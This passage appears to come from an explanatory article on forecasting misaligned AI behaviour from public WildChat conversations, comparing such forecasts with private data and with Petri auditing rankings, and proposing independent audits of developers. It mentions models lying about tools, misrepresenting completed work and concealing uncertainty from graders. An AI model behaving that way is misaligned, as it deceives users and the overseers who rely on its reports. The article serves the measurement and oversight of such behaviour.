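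The public data works much less well for agentic behaviours, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for the six behaviours in this group were about 37 times as large as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6x across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, since six of the eight are in the group. They may have averaged the errors differently, as a few predictions near zero can produce enormous ratios. It is still plausible that the data works less well for agentic behaviours, because about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

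Hiding the chain of thought from the grader, to match what most outsiders can see, raised the mean forecast error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6x to 4.0x but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't check whether the chain of thought expressed uncertainty.

WildChat can also be used to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model,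 so this doesn't rule out a shared bias. Agreement between the two tests also doesn't show that either matches the rates of misalignment in ordinary use.

Outsiders can use WildChat to produce a rival forecast, but not to check whether a developer's forecast came true, because the outcome is in the developer's private traffic. Even the accuracy figures for WildChat come from researchers at OpenAI, who compared the predictions with data that nobody else can see.

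An independent auditor would need access to the developer's records, but wouldn't necessarily have to read people's conversations. The developer could publish the forecast and the grader's instructions before release. After the outcome period, the auditor could choose the random sample, watch the developer run the grader on it, and publish only the counts. People with permission would still need to read some of the conversations to confirm that the labels were right. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers could also help outsiders by collecting newer conversations from users who agree to share them, including long tasks with tools, and testing how well these predict private rates.
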